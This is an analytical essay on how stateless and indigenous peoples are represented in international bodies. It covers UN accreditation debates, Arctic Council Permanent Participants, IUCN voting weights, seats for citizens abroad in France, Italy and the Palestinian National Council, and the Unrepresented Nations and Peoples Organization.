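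The Human Rights Council went a little further in October 2024, when it adopted resolution 57/15 without a vote. The resolution lets indigenous peoples' own institutions take part, without an NGO's sponsorship, in two of the Council's yearly discussions, one with the Expert Mechanism and one with the Special Rapporteur on indigenous rights. The Council scheduled ninety minutes for the first of these in September 2026. Indigenous institutions can still take part in the rest of the Council's work only as NGOs or with one.

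Governments and indigenous representatives discussed a wider status for indigenous peoples at the Human Rights Council during the two Geneva meetings in 2024. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the meetings' co-facilitators then recommended such a status in *Discussions and outcomes of the two intersessional meetings* (2025). Accredited peoples could attend at least the Council meetings open to NGOs and would get at least as much speaking time as NGOs. Some governments suggested two reserved seats. Ghazali Ohorella of the International Indian Treaty Council wanted indigenous peoples to have all the rights of observer states. But many indigenous participants asked for observer status without a vote, so states would still make every decision even if the Council granted that request in full. In October 2025 the Council agreed only to continue the discussion.

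### The decision of 31 August 2026

The ambassadors of the Bahamas and Namibia led the Assembly's talks at its 80th session, with advisers from indigenous peoples. The talks produced draft A/80/L.107. According to IISD (2026), the draft passed a "silence procedure", in which a text goes forward unless a government objects by a deadline. The Assembly still held a recorded vote on 31 August 2026 and adopted the draft by 139 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to a United Nations transcript.

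The resolution does not create a new status. It keeps the subject on the Assembly's agenda and schedules the next steps:

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the 83rd session opens in September 2028 | The Secretary-General gathers information on current practices and on barriers to participation |
| The Permanent Forum's 28th session, due in 2029 | A workshop of up to three days for governments and indigenous peoples |
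| The 84th or 85th session, opening in September 2029 and September 2030 | The Assembly's president appoints two new co-facilitators and two indigenous advisers |

The leaders of the next negotiations will take up their posts at least 15 years after the 2014 conference. They will also miss the second World Conference on Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly plans to hold in 2028, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly Adopts Annual Resolution "Rights of Indigenous Peoples"*. UN officials estimated that consultants for the study of barriers would cost about $269,000, and said the UN could do the work only as far as existing funds allowed. Because the UN is short of cash, the study may lack depth.

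Canada, speaking for 16 countries, called the resolution an important step forward. Guatemala was pleased that the issue would stay on the agenda. Keeping it there is a modest achievement for a process that was supposed to produce institutional steps in this session, although a stronger text might have lost many of the 139 votes.

The United States voted against the resolution because it saw the text as an attempt to give non-state entities "a quasi-sovereign status" at an organization of sovereign states. Its delegate argued that representation comes from democratic institutions at home. That is a reasonable answer for people whose governments listen to them, but it does not help a people that the majority regularly outvotes. New Zealand abstained because of its government's position on the Declaration, which it considers non-binding. Iran abstained because it wanted consensus among states.

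Several governments that voted for the resolution disagreed about what they were supporting. Russia insisted that states keep "the key role" in selecting genuine indigenous representatives. Indonesia wanted the indigenous advisers to take full account of governments' views. India repeated its view that all Indians are indigenous and concluded that the resolution's main provisions do not apply to it.

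### Who would accredit indigenous governments

The hardest question is who would decide whether an applicant body represents an indigenous people. At the Geneva meetings, most governments that spoke and nearly all indigenous participants agreed that state recognition could count as evidence but should not be required. A few governments wanted to require it. The agreement may be weaker than it looks, because one delegation complained that few states attended the first meeting.

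A recognition requirement would shut out many peoples in Asia, as the region's caucus pointed out in July 2026. If India's view prevailed, even its Scheduled Tribes could not qualify. The Taíno of the Caribbean would also have difficulty. More than 112,000 people identified as Taíno in the 2020 United States census, but the US government recognizes no Taíno tribe.

Participants in Geneva proposed several designs for an accrediting body. Most favored decisions by simple majority. The table applies if every member votes and a tie means rejection.

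| Who would accredit | Could states or their nominees block an application? |
|---|---|
| Seven members nominated by indigenous peoples | No |
| The Expert Mechanism, with a new mandate | Not directly, but the Human Rights Council appoints its members |
| Seven indigenous members and five from states | Only if an indigenous member joined them |
| Seven indigenous nominees and seven state nominees | Yes, by voting together |
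| The Expert Mechanism and seven state nominees | Yes, by voting together |
| The existing committee on NGOs | Yes, since all its members are states |

A rule against vetoes would not be enough on its own, because with equal numbers on each side, states could keep a people out without a formal veto. OHCHR recommended a new, independent body whose members all come from indigenous peoples, with the Expert Mechanism filling in until it exists. The Expert Mechanism supports this but has warned that it would need more staff and money even to fill that role temporarily.

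Governments have a legitimate interest in the outcome, since an accredited body would speak for some of their citizens. Russia's concern about organizations that outsiders fund for political purposes also has some basis, given how Poland and Germany used minority petitions between the wars. But an accrediting body could hear governments' evidence without giving them a vote. It could consider the factors OHCHR lists, which include recognition by other indigenous peoples, ties to a territory, common ancestry, and institutions that the people chose by its own procedures. Indigenous participants wanted to apply such factors flexibly, because a strict checklist would amount to the official definition they have long resisted. Flexibility would give the body a lot of discretion, so it would have to explain its decisions.

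OHCHR recommended that rejected applicants receive reasons and a right of appeal, but it recommended no similar procedure for members of a people who think the wrong institution has been accredited. Such disputes are likely. At the October 2024 meeting Kenneth Deer, who spoke for a coalition of indigenous organizations, recalled Deskaheh's journey to Geneva a century earlier. The Six Nations still have both their hereditary council and the elected one that Canada imposed. If recognition by Canada were decisive, only the elected council could represent them. Article 18 seems to favor the hereditary council, but some members of the Six Nations accept the elected one. Accrediting both would avoid choosing between them, but the two delegations might contradict each other.

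## Indigenous organizations beside states in the Arctic Council and the IUCN

The Arctic Council, a forum of the eight states with Arctic territory, avoided much of this dispute over accreditation by naming indigenous organizations in its founding document. These organizations sit beside governments at its meetings, and the governments must consult them, but only the governments can vote. In the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a far larger body best known for its Red List of threatened species, indigenous organizations can vote, but other members greatly outnumber them.

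### Eight members and six Permanent Participants

Eight governments founded the Arctic Council by signing the Ottawa Declaration on 19 September 1996. The declaration lists Canada, Denmark (through Greenland), Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States as members. They decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The declaration also creates the status of Permanent Participant, which gives indigenous organizations "active participation and full consultation" but no formal part in the consensus.

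The declaration named three Permanent Participants: the Inuit Circumpolar Council (then the Inuit Circumpolar Conference), the Saami Council and an association of Russia's northern peoples. Aleut, Athabaskan and Gwich'in organizations joined by 2000. Barnes (2026) says in *Co-constituting the Arctic Council* that the six represent more than 650,000 people. An article in Debates Indígenas, co-written by staff of the participants' secretariat, puts the Arctic's indigenous population at over 500,000, about a tenth of the region's population.

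Any other applicant needs a membership that is mostly indigenous to the Arctic, and must represent either one people living in more than one Arctic state or several peoples in a single one. P in the earlier example would count as one people in more than one state, because a border divides it. A people living in only one state, such as the Nenets of Russia, has to share a seat with others. The members decide whether an applicant qualifies, and any one government can keep it out.

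Permanent Participants must also be fewer than the member states. The Council has eight members, so it can have at most seven Permanent Participants, which leaves one place open. The limit is odd because Permanent Participants have no vote and could not outvote the states however many there were. It would matter more if the Council ever gave them votes.

Non-Arctic states can only be observers, who rank below the Permanent Participants. China, an observer since 2013, therefore has a lower standing than an organization representing about 9,000 Gwich'in. But the Council mostly produces research and non-binding recommendations, and it does not deal with military security. The eight member states have negotiated three binding agreements through it, on rescue, oil spills and scientific cooperation, and they are the only parties to those agreements.

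### How an objection works without a vote

A Permanent Participant can block a proposal by persuading just one of the eight governments to withhold its agreement. Barnes cites research by Andrew Chater, who considers it highly unlikely that all eight would approve something a Permanent Participant had openly opposed. Edward Alexander of Gwich'in Council International told Barnes that governments had held back and reconsidered whenever his organization objected. James Gamble, a former head of the Aleut association, had never seen the Council proceed without addressing a substantive issue that the participants considered urgent.

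This informal veto depends on having a friendly government. Inuit live in four Arctic states and can approach each of them, while the Russian association's members all live under one government, which may be the one they want to oppose. The veto also cannot get a proposal adopted. In 2019 the United States rejected the words "climate change", and a ministerial meeting ended without a declaration for the first time. Inuit leaders condemned the outcome but could not change it.

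Governments can also meet outside the Arctic Council. In 2008 the five states bordering the Arctic Ocean met in Greenland without the indigenous organizations and issued a declaration on how they would govern the ocean.

### What studies of their influence found

Barnes interviewed 14 people from Permanent Participants, member states and observers, and analysed the Council's 14 declarations and joint statements from 1996 to 2021. The first declaration recognized traditional knowledge. In 2009 ministers recommended using it in Council projects and explicitly mentioned indigenous rights for the first time. They first mentioned the UN declaration on those rights in 2021, 14 years after the General Assembly adopted it.

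Most interviewees described the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment of 2004 as a turning point because its lead scientist brought indigenous organizations and their knowledge into the research. One said the assessment helped change the common picture of indigenous peoples from victims of climate change to people with solutions.

The declarations show when governments adopted new language but not why. Canada's law on the UN declaration also dates from 2021, so a change in Canadian policy could explain the Council's new wording just as well as lobbying could. Barnes used the interviews to consider such explanations, but many interviewees had spent years working in or with the Council and had reason to think their work mattered. Barnes did not count how many of the participants' proposals governments accepted, weakened or ignored. Such a count would be better evidence of influence, though the back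 channels that participants use leave few records.

*Indigenous Participation in the Arctic Council* (Stevenson, 2023), a master's thesis, is more critical and concludes that states still set the terms of participation. It compares two reports from a Council project on "meaningful engagement" with interviews of six people who had worked with the Council or studied it. An indigenous expert who had taken part in the founding negotiations said that indigenous knowledge too often "takes a second place to scientific knowledge". Henry Huntington, a consultant, said that nobody would have needed the project if the 1996 promise had worked as people hoped. All six interviewees lived in North America, and Stevenson found them partly through one another's recommendations, so the thesis cannot show how widespread these views are.

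Both studies support the conclusion that governments listen to the Permanent Participants, especially in the working groups where experts draft reports, but nobody has shown how often this changes what governments decide.

### Money and staff

The Permanent Participants' right to attend every Arctic Council meeting is worth less when they cannot afford to send anyone. The Council has six working groups and an expert group, besides the meetings of senior officials. According to Barnes, a state may have dozens of experts and diplomats across these meetings, while the Permanent Participants have no diplomatic corps and little money of their own. They launched the Álgu Fund to strengthen their capacity, and the Council acknowledged it in its 2017 declaration, but they are still short of funds. A government that wanted to avoid their scrutiny could propose more projects than they could follow,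 without refusing to consult them.

The Indigenous Peoples' Secretariat, founded two years before the Council, provides some administrative help. The Secretariat's board has a member from each of the six organizations and three representatives of states.

Governments rotate their delegates to the Arctic Council, while some indigenous representatives have attended for decades and know its procedures and past projects better than the state officials do.

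### Russia's 2012 suspension of its indigenous association

A Permanent Participant also depends on the government of the country where it is registered. In November 2012, Russia's justice ministry ordered the Russian association, RAIPON, to suspend its activities for several months, saying its charter did not comply with Russian law. Many of its supporters believed the real reason was its criticism of oil, gas and mining projects on indigenous land. Senior officials of the Arctic states and the other Permanent Participants expressed concern about RAIPON's absence and asked for its return.

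The ministry lifted the suspension in March 2013, after RAIPON changed its charter. Later that month, RAIPON's congress elected Grigory Ledkov, a member of parliament for Russia's ruling party, as president. Pavel Sulyandziga, a more independent candidate, had led in early voting but withdrew.

The Arctic Council's rules had preserved RAIPON's seat but did not protect its independence. Canada had done something similar to the Six Nations in 1924, when it replaced the council that had sent Deskaheh to Geneva. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, RAIPON's leadership supported the war. Indigenous activists in exile founded a rival committee to speak for Russia's indigenous peoples, but it has no seat in the Arctic Council.

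### Participation after the 2022 pause

After the invasion, the other seven governments stopped taking part in the Council. Barnes notes that they did not consult the Permanent Participants first, although all of these except RAIPON condemned Russia's actions. The governments could reply that each state decides for itself whether to attend a meeting, so this was not a Council decision requiring consultation. That may be legally correct, but it means the Permanent Participants have a right to be consulted only while the states are willing to meet.

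The other seven member states later resumed some projects without Russia, and the working groups have since restarted online with all eight. Political-level meetings were still on hold in 2026, according to Debates Indígenas, but no member state had left.

Norway, which chaired the Council from 2023 to 2025, could not bring senior officials from all eight states together, so it began holding separate meetings with the Permanent Participants. Denmark has continued these, including one in Tromsø and online in February 2026. The indigenous organizations may now have more of the chair's attention, but they have lost the meetings where ministers from every Arctic state heard them in public. Evan Bloom, a former American official, told Barnes that when indigenous representatives spoke publicly at the Council, their own government had to listen, even if it gave them little attention at home.

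The war also divided peoples who live on both sides of Russia's border. In April 2022 the Saami Council suspended formal cooperation with its member organizations in Russia.

The Inuit and Saami organizations have unsuccessfully proposed becoming full and equal partners of the states. In 2024 the Inuit Circumpolar Council proposed a smaller change, in which Permanent Participants would co-chair the working groups and, eventually, the Arctic Council. A co-chair could shape the agenda, but the eight states would still make the decisions.

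### Who votes in the IUCN

Governments and NGOs founded the IUCN in 1948. At its 2016 congress in Hawaii, members voted to create a separate membership category for indigenous peoples' organizations, as Mongabay's *IUCN to create new category of membership for indigenous peoples organizations* (2016) reported. The table combines voting rights from IUCN's *Statutes, including Rules of Procedure of the World Conservation Congress, and Regulations* (2025) with membership figures from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025).

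| Category | Members | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 states | Three per state, one of which its member agencies, if any, cast jointly |
| A | 32 subnational governments | One for all those in the same state |
| B | 1,143 national NGOs | One each |
| B | 99 international NGOs | Two each |
| C | 39 indigenous peoples' organizations | One each |
| D | 58 affiliates | None |

The IUCN counts these votes in what are in effect two houses, one for governments and one for Categories B and C together. An ordinary motion needs more than half of the votes cast in each house, excluding abstentions. Before the 2025 congress, amending the statutes took two thirds in each house, according to the text reproduced in IUCN (2025). The same two houses decide the online ballots held before each congress, according to IUCN (2025). Expelling a member takes a two-thirds majority in the member's own house only,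 and only states can vote to expel a state.

The IUCN's members pooled the votes deliberately. The resolution that created the new category, IUCN (2016), also changed the rule for overturning decisions on membership. The old rule required two thirds in "each Category" of voting members, so adding a third category without changing that wording would have let indigenous organizations block a reversal on their own. The new rule requires two thirds of Category A and two thirds of Categories B and C combined.

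The separate category therefore recognizes indigenous organizations without giving them more votes than NGOs. It can give them fewer, since an international NGO has two votes and an indigenous organization that represents a people in several countries has one. An indigenous organization must also show that conservation is one of its central purposes and that it has a substantial record of conservation work, so an indigenous government mainly concerned with language or schools could not join just because it represents a people.

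IUCN's *Establishment of an elected Indigenous Councillor position* (2021) gave indigenous members a reserved seat on the governing council. Under the current statutes, the Indigenous Councillor has one of about 40 votes there. The council also decides, by a two-thirds majority, which new indigenous organizations to admit.

### When 39 votes are decisive

If every member in the second house votes, national NGOs have 1,143 votes, international NGOs have 198 and indigenous organizations have 39, or 2.8% of the 1,380 total. The table shows what happens in that house if the indigenous organizations vote as a bloc.

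| NGO votes for, out of 1,341 | Indigenous members support | They abstain | They oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Fails, 679 to 701 | Fails, 640 to 701 | Fails, 640 to 740 |
| 660 | Passes, 699 to 681 | Fails, 660 to 681 | Fails, 660 to 720 |
| 680 | Passes, 719 to 661 | Passes, 680 to 661 | Fails, 680 to 700 |
| 700 | Passes, 739 to 641 | Passes, 700 to 641 | Passes, 700 to 680 |

The indigenous block decides the result when 652 to 690 NGO votes (about 48.6% to 51.5%) favour the motion. Outside that range, the NGOs decide by themselves.

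Low turnout among NGOs gives the indigenous members more influence. If NGOs cast only 600 votes and all 39 indigenous organizations vote as a block, they decide the outcome when 281 to 319 of the NGO votes (46.8% to 53.2%) are in favour. But members lose their vote if they fall a year behind with their dues. At the 2025 congress, several civil society groups said that weak national currencies made the dues hard to pay, a problem that poorer indigenous organizations probably share.

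The motion must also pass among governments. Leaving aside subnational governments and the agencies of non-member states, the 92 states have 276 votes. If each state casts its three votes the same way, 46 states can defeat a motion that every NGO and indigenous organization supports.

### Motions carried and lost

The 2016 congress that created the indigenous category also passed a motion asking businesses to treat protected areas as off limits to damaging industry. Mongabay reports that the motion called for respect for indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent. At the 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi, members adopted one motion on indigenous languages and traditional knowledge and another, listed in IUCN's *6th Sitting vote results* (2025), on "scaling-up Indigenous leadership". These motions show that indigenous members have allies, but they are weak evidence of voting power, because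 39 votes cannot pass a motion without hundreds of others.

The vote was closer on Motion 133, which proposed a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems. According to the explanatory note published by IUCN, the worldviews behind some of these projects might conflict with the perspectives of some indigenous communities. Grist reports that indigenous-led groups were among those lobbying for the moratorium. Members approved five amendments and then narrowly rejected the motion. IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists it as not approved. The congress adopted a separate policy that allows case-by-case decisions on such projects.

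GMWatch, a campaign group, reports in *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) that the moratorium failed by a single vote, but does not say in which house. If the motion fell one vote short in the combined house, a single indigenous organization could have saved it by changing sides, but if it fell short among governments, all 39 indigenous organizations together could not have changed the result. Not all groups that work on indigenous rights supported the moratorium. GMWatch lists the Forest Peoples Programme, a British NGO that defends forest peoples' land rights, among those that voted for the competing policy.

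### Consultation or a vote

If most governments and NGOs supported a proposed protected area that would close indigenous hunting grounds, the Permanent Participants in the Arctic Council could stop it if one of the eight governments took their side. In the IUCN, the 39 indigenous organizations would lose the vote. But if the indigenous organizations proposed a plan and only one government objected, the Arctic Council would drop it, while the IUCN could adopt it. Consultation under a consensus rule is therefore more useful to a people defending what it already has, while a vote is more useful for seeking a change that some governments oppose.

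A body that decides by majority is also less likely to stop working when its members quarrel. Russian and Ukrainian delegates argued about sanctions at the IUCN congress in October 2025, and the congress still voted. By then, the Arctic Council's political meetings had been on hold for more than three years.

However, new members can dilute a vote. The IUCN admitted 341 members between its 2021 and 2025 congresses, and each new NGO reduces the indigenous share of the combined house. Indigenous peoples are usually estimated to make up about 6% of the world's population. To match that share at the present number of NGOs, the IUCN would need 86 indigenous organizations, and it expects more to join. The Arctic Council's six Permanent Participants do not face this dilution, because new observers rank below them and only one more Permanent Participant can be admitted.

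The IUCN could protect its indigenous members from being outvoted by requiring a separate majority of Category C on motions about indigenous land. Twenty of the current 39 organizations could then block such a motion. Since each has one vote whatever its size, those twenty might represent only a small minority of the people concerned. Members would also disagree about which motions qualified. The moratorium on genetic engineering would have been hard to classify, because engineered animals and plants could spread to indigenous land even though the motion was not specifically about it.

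## Votes and seats for citizens abroad

Some countries give citizens who live abroad a vote but limit its weight, as the IUCN does with its indigenous members. These citizens elect fewer members of parliament than the same number of voters would at home. Voting from abroad, known as external voting, matters for global schemes because emigrants have ties to two governments, either of which could claim to speak for them. The UN estimates that about 304 million people, 3.7% of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024.

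### Who can vote from abroad

Some countries offer no vote from abroad. Ireland excludes nearly all its emigrants from general elections, with exceptions for groups such as diplomats and soldiers, and Taiwan's citizens must return home to vote.

Britain and the United States count emigrants' votes in the place where they lived before leaving. Since Britain abolished its 15-year limit on voting from abroad in 2024, someone who left Leeds in 1980 can vote there for life. That vote counts as much as a resident's, but emigrants are spread over hundreds of districts, and there are rarely enough of them in any one district to interest its candidates.

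More than a dozen countries, including Algeria, Croatia, France, Italy, Portugal and Tunisia, have overseas constituencies where citizens abroad elect their own members of parliament. Lawmakers decide how many of these members there are.

The *Voting from Abroad Database* of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that studies elections, covers 216 countries and territories. In Africa, 28 of 54 countries allow voting from abroad in legislative elections and 32 in presidential ones, while 13 don't allow it at all. In the Americas, 17 of 42 countries allow it in legislative elections and 19 in presidential ones, while 15 don't allow it at all. In Asia, 27 of 48 countries allow it in legislative elections but only 18 in presidential ones, probably because many Asian countries do not elect a president directly. These counts do not separate votes in a home district from votes in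 an overseas constituency, and some of the database's country entries are still based on research for a 2007 handbook.

*The Extraterritorial Voting Rights and Restrictions Dataset (1950–2020)* finds that over 140 countries had given the vote to roughly 200 million emigrants, but far fewer emigrants can use it. For example, several million Venezuelans of voting age live abroad, but only about 69,000 were registered to vote from abroad in the 2024 presidential election.

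### How France and Italy limit the weight of emigrants

The table covers the lower houses of parliament. French turnout is for the first round, and "at home" includes Réunion and France's other overseas territories.

| | France, 2024 | Italy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All seats | 577 | 400 |
| Seats for citizens abroad | 11 | 8 |
| Registered voters abroad | 1.7 million | 4.7 million |
| Registered voters per seat abroad | 155,000 | 590,000 |
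| Registered voters per seat at home | 84,000 | 117,000 |
| Turnout abroad | About 37% | About 26% |
| Turnout at home | About 68% | About 64% |

France and Italy both give emigrants about 2% of the seats, although emigrants are 3.4% of registered voters in France and more than 9% in Italy. If seats were allocated in proportion to registered voters, the French abroad would have about 20 and the Italians abroad about 37. An Italian registered in Buenos Aires therefore has about a fifth of the voting weight of one registered in Bologna.

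Low turnout abroad offsets some of this underrepresentation. In France in 2024, about 57,000 votes were cast per seat both at home and abroad, so each vote counted for about the same. Turnout abroad was unusually high that year, after being under a quarter in 2022. In Italy there were still about twice as many votes per seat abroad as at home.

Italy's constitution fixes the number of overseas seats, so each seat represents more voters as the electorate abroad grows. When Italian voters approved a smaller parliament in 2020, the overseas seats fell from 12 to 8 in the lower house and from 6 to 4 in the Senate. By the referendums of June 2025, the number of voters abroad had grown to about 5.3 million. Many are descendants of emigrants and have never lived in Italy. In 2025 Italy stopped most people born abroad from inheriting citizenship through an ancestor more distant than a grandparent,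 which also limits the number of overseas voters.

A small bloc of overseas seats can still decide who governs. In 2006 Romano Prodi's centre-left coalition won slightly fewer Senate seats within Italy than its opponents, but it took four of the six overseas seats and finished ahead by 158 to 156.

The limit also applies only to parliament. In a French presidential election, a vote from Montreal counts as much as one from Marseille. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of all eligible voters, including those abroad, take part. If a quarter of the 5.3 million voters abroad take part, turnout within Italy has to reach about 53%. Emigrants who don't vote therefore make the law harder to repeal, whatever they think of it.

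### Counting an emigrant once

In a global scheme, an emigrant could add to the weight of the country they live in, the country they hold a passport from, both or neither. Suppose Home has 10 million nationals, 1 million of whom live in Host. Host has 9 million nationals, all living there, so the two countries have 19 million people in total.

| Who counts the 1 million emigrants | Home | Host | Total |
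|---|---|---|---|
| Host, because they live there | 9 million | 10 million | 19 million |
| Home, because they are its nationals | 10 million | 9 million | 19 million |
| Both | 10 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Neither | 9 million | 9 million | 18 million |

Each government would prefer the rule that includes the emigrants in its own total. If both report totals that include them, the body counts a million people twice. The error is easy to miss because Home and Host have equal weight whether both count the emigrants or neither does.

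Counting people by nationality would include those with two passports twice and leave out stateless people. Counting by residence, as the UN's population estimates do, avoids both problems. But most countries let only their own citizens vote in national elections, so counting by residence gives Host the weight of a million people, most of whom cannot vote there.

Double voting is a separate problem that has already arisen in European Parliament elections. EU citizens may vote either where they live or in their country of nationality, but only once. In 2014 the editor of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, a citizen of both Germany and Italy, said on television that he had voted in both countries' elections. EU governments exchange lists of voters to prevent this, but a government may not know that one of its citizens has a second passport.

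A workable rule for a global body would assign each person to one place, normally where they have lived for the past year, and let people who cannot vote there choose their country of nationality instead. Their weight would move with their vote, so the country they live in would lose a person whom their country of nationality gained. Enforcing this would require matching records across borders. A neutral body would have to do the matching, because exiles could reasonably object to their former government learning where they were.

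### Who fills the Palestinian diaspora's seats

France and Italy can set up polling places in their consulates or send ballots by post. Voting is harder to organize for Palestinians abroad, because many are stateless refugees and some host governments do not want a Palestinian election on their territory.

The Palestinian National Council, the PLO's parliament since 1964, is meant to represent them. Its charter requires elections, but The National (2026) notes that none had taken place. Until now, the PLO had filled the seats by appointment and factional quotas, and membership had reached 747.

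In February 2026 President Mahmoud Abbas called the first direct election to the Palestinian National Council for 1 November, to be held "wherever possible" inside and outside Palestine. Rules he approved in June cut the council to 350 members, 200 for the Palestinian territories and 150 for Palestinians abroad (WAFA, *President Abbas ratifies Palestinian National Council's electoral system*, 2026). The diaspora's share cannot be reduced. The Jerusalem Post's *PLO advances PNC restructuring as Palestinian elections approach* instead lists 132 members from the territories and 67 chosen by factions, but 132 was the size of the Legislative Council, the parliament for the West Bank and Gaza, before Abbas enlarged it to 200.

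The Palestinian diaspora's 43% of the seats is a far larger share than emigrants have in the French or Italian parliament, but the diaspora is also far larger relative to the population at home. Roughly 7 to 8 million Palestinians live outside the territories and Israel, or about 50,000 per seat, compared with about 27,500 per seat in the territories. A Palestinian abroad would therefore have a little over half the weight of one at home, much like a registered French voter abroad.

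The more serious weakness is how people get the seats. Where a direct vote is impossible, the rules allow an electoral college, then an agreement among local Palestinian groups, and finally appointment. In practice, the organizers started with electoral colleges. On 6 September, a meeting at the Palestinian embassy in Kuwait chose two members from nine candidates, according to WAFA's *Two Palestinian community representatives elected to new PNC in Kuwait* (2026). The committee that oversaw the meeting included Yasser Abbas, the president's son. Similar meetings chose one member in Bahrain and two in Qatar. In Lebanon, whose Palestinian refugees mostly have no other country to vote in, organizers postponed an electoral college on 3 October, the day before it was due to meet, according to the Palestinian news agency Safa (2026).

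Host governments are part of the explanation. In *Abbas announces Palestinian elections after donor states ‘vetoed’ wider vote* (Halabi, 2026), Palestinian officials say that Arab states refused to host voting. The Jerusalem Post adds that no direct vote was planned in Jordan, which has more Palestinian refugees than any other country.

This does not explain why the election committee also chose an electoral college in Sweden. Khalil Assi, an activist there, told the Palestinian Information Center (2026) that the committee's delegation had ruled out a direct vote even if the Swedish authorities allowed one. His group accepts electoral colleges where voting is impossible but wants the committee to show first that it is. This is one side's account, but a direct vote in Sweden seems feasible, and Tibetan exiles already elect their leaders in many host countries.

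Critics suspect a political motive. Members must accept the PLO's program and its international commitments, which makes it hard for Hamas, the PLO's main Islamist rival, to take part. On 9 September, Hamas and six other factions accused the leadership of replacing election with appointment, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026). Hamas has an obvious interest in saying so, but federations of Palestinian communities in Europe and Latin America made the same objection. Middle East Monitor's *More than 1,000 Palestinian figures call for an elected National Council* (2026) describes a broader appeal.

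Under the June rules, members of the Legislative Council automatically fill the National Council's 200 seats for the territories when the two elections coincide. The Legislative Council election, the first in 20 years, was due on 28 November, but on 10 October the PLO's executive committee postponed it as well, citing Israeli attacks and restrictions, the continued presence of Israeli forces in Gaza, and settler violence in the West Bank (WAFA's *PLO Executive Committee approves postponement of Palestinian elections to September 2027* (2026)). Abbas rescheduled it for 11 September 2027, together with a presidential election. At the end of November, the foreign ministry said the vote could take place in the first half of 2027 if conditions improved (Xu's *巴勒斯坦重申将于明年9月举行总统和立法委员会选举* (2026)).

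The conditions the committee described would make any election in Gaza dangerous, but they do not prevent voting in Stockholm or Santiago. The postponement announcements gave no new date for a direct vote abroad.

### Voting on laws that others live under

The main objection to external voting is that emigrants help choose laws they do not have to obey. An Italian in Argentina can vote for a party that would raise taxes in Italy and not have to pay them. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra argues on this ground that people who have settled abroad permanently should not vote in their country of origin. In a 2012 case against Greece, the European Court of Human Rights found that European human rights law does not require governments to offer a vote from abroad.

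Emigrants still live under some of their country of nationality's laws, including those that determine whether they can return, whether their children inherit citizenship, and often what pension they receive. Many also plan to go back or support relatives there. Under Bauböck's stakeholder principle, such ties justify a vote for emigrants but usually not for their grandchildren. Fixed overseas seats are a rough compromise because they limit the influence of distant descendants but reduce the weight of a recent emigrant's vote just as much.

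The objection is much weaker when people did not choose to leave. If exiles lost their vote, a government could improve its chances at the next election by driving its opponents out. A time limit like Britain's old one would have the same effect more slowly, because the government could keep its opponents out until the limit expired. Exiles may also have no vote anywhere else, while settled emigrants can often become citizens of their new country.

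What each body decides also matters for Palestinians. The Legislative Council makes laws for the West Bank and Gaza, and only their residents elect it. The National Council sets the PLO's policy, including its position on whether refugees may return, which affects a family in a Lebanese camp at least as much as one in Ramallah. Giving the diaspora seats only in the National Council therefore answers most of the objection.

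Giving votes and seats to citizens abroad fits less well for the many Palestinians in Jordan who are Jordanian citizens and vote there. They have a claim to a say over return, but a global body that weighted Jordan and the PLO separately by population would have to decide which of the two could count them.

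## The Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization and governments in exile

Palestinians abroad have the PLO's delegation at the UN, though few of them have ever voted for anyone in the PLO. Most other peoples without a state have no delegation there. In February 1991, leaders of several such peoples met at the Peace Palace in The Hague, the seat of the International Court of Justice, and founded the Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization (UNPO).

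UNPO's members are indigenous peoples, minorities, and occupied or unrecognized territories, with very different aims. According to Global Human Rights Direct's *Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization (UNPO)*, they share only inadequate representation in bodies such as the UN. The president, Rubina Greenwood, campaigns for the Sindhis of Pakistan. One vice-president used to lead the Catalan National Assembly, which wants independence from Spain, and the other belongs to a South African party that draws most of its support from Afrikaners. Tibet and Taiwan are members too. UNPO's *Current members* puts the total at over 40, while *Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives 39.

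### How a people joins

UNPO's covenant, which members last amended in 2023, defines a people as a group with a common heritage and the will to decide its own future. Each people joins through one organization, which can be a government, a liberation movement or another leadership body, at home or in exile. The organization must reject violence, have "a form of democratic governance" and be recognized by "a substantial section" of the people.

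Applicants to the UNPO pay a non-refundable fee of €1,000, and the secretariat investigates whether they are representative. The 11-member presidency then interviews them and decides, and the existing members ratify the decision by simple majority. States have no part in the process, and many indigenous participants want the same for accreditation at the UN. But existing UNPO members have some of the privileges that states have at the UN. They hear about applications in advance and can object, and the presidency must consider whether a new member would harm their interests.

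The covenant sets no minimum for a "substantial section", so an organization that most of its people reject might still qualify. It requires a democratic leadership structure but no election among the people as a whole. Members of the people concerned have no formal right to object to an application, although the presidency can later suspend an organization that seriously breaches the covenant.

Each delegation has one vote in UNPO's assembly, however many people it represents, just as each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Each member also owes the same annual fee of €3,000. If all 39 members paid, UNPO would receive €117,000, enough for only a few employees in western Europe. The covenant therefore also allows UNPO to accept money from international organizations, companies and private donors.

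### Speaking at the UN through other organizations

UNPO membership gives nobody the right to speak at the UN. UNPO trains its members' representatives in diplomacy and helps them use UN procedures. But these representatives, like those of indigenous governments, can usually attend meetings only as delegates of an accredited NGO. Bringing them can put the NGO's accreditation at risk, because the committee of states that reviews NGOs' applications can also recommend withdrawing it. In 2000 Russia complained that the Transnational Radical Party, an NGO based in Rome, had let a Chechen representative speak at the UN's human rights commission. The committee recommended suspending the party, but ECOSOC declined.

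China has used similar pressure against the World Uyghur Congress, which represents the Uyghurs of Xinjiang in the UNPO. In April 2017 UN security officers removed one of its leaders, Dolkun Isa, from the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues in New York, although he had registered as an NGO participant. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who then headed the responsible UN department, later said on Chinese television that he had ordered the removal. In 2018 China asked the NGO committee to withdraw the status of the Society for Threatened Peoples, a German organization that had registered Isa, but dropped the request after Germany and the United States objected. Neither of these NGOs lost its status, but one with less government support might not risk helping such activists.

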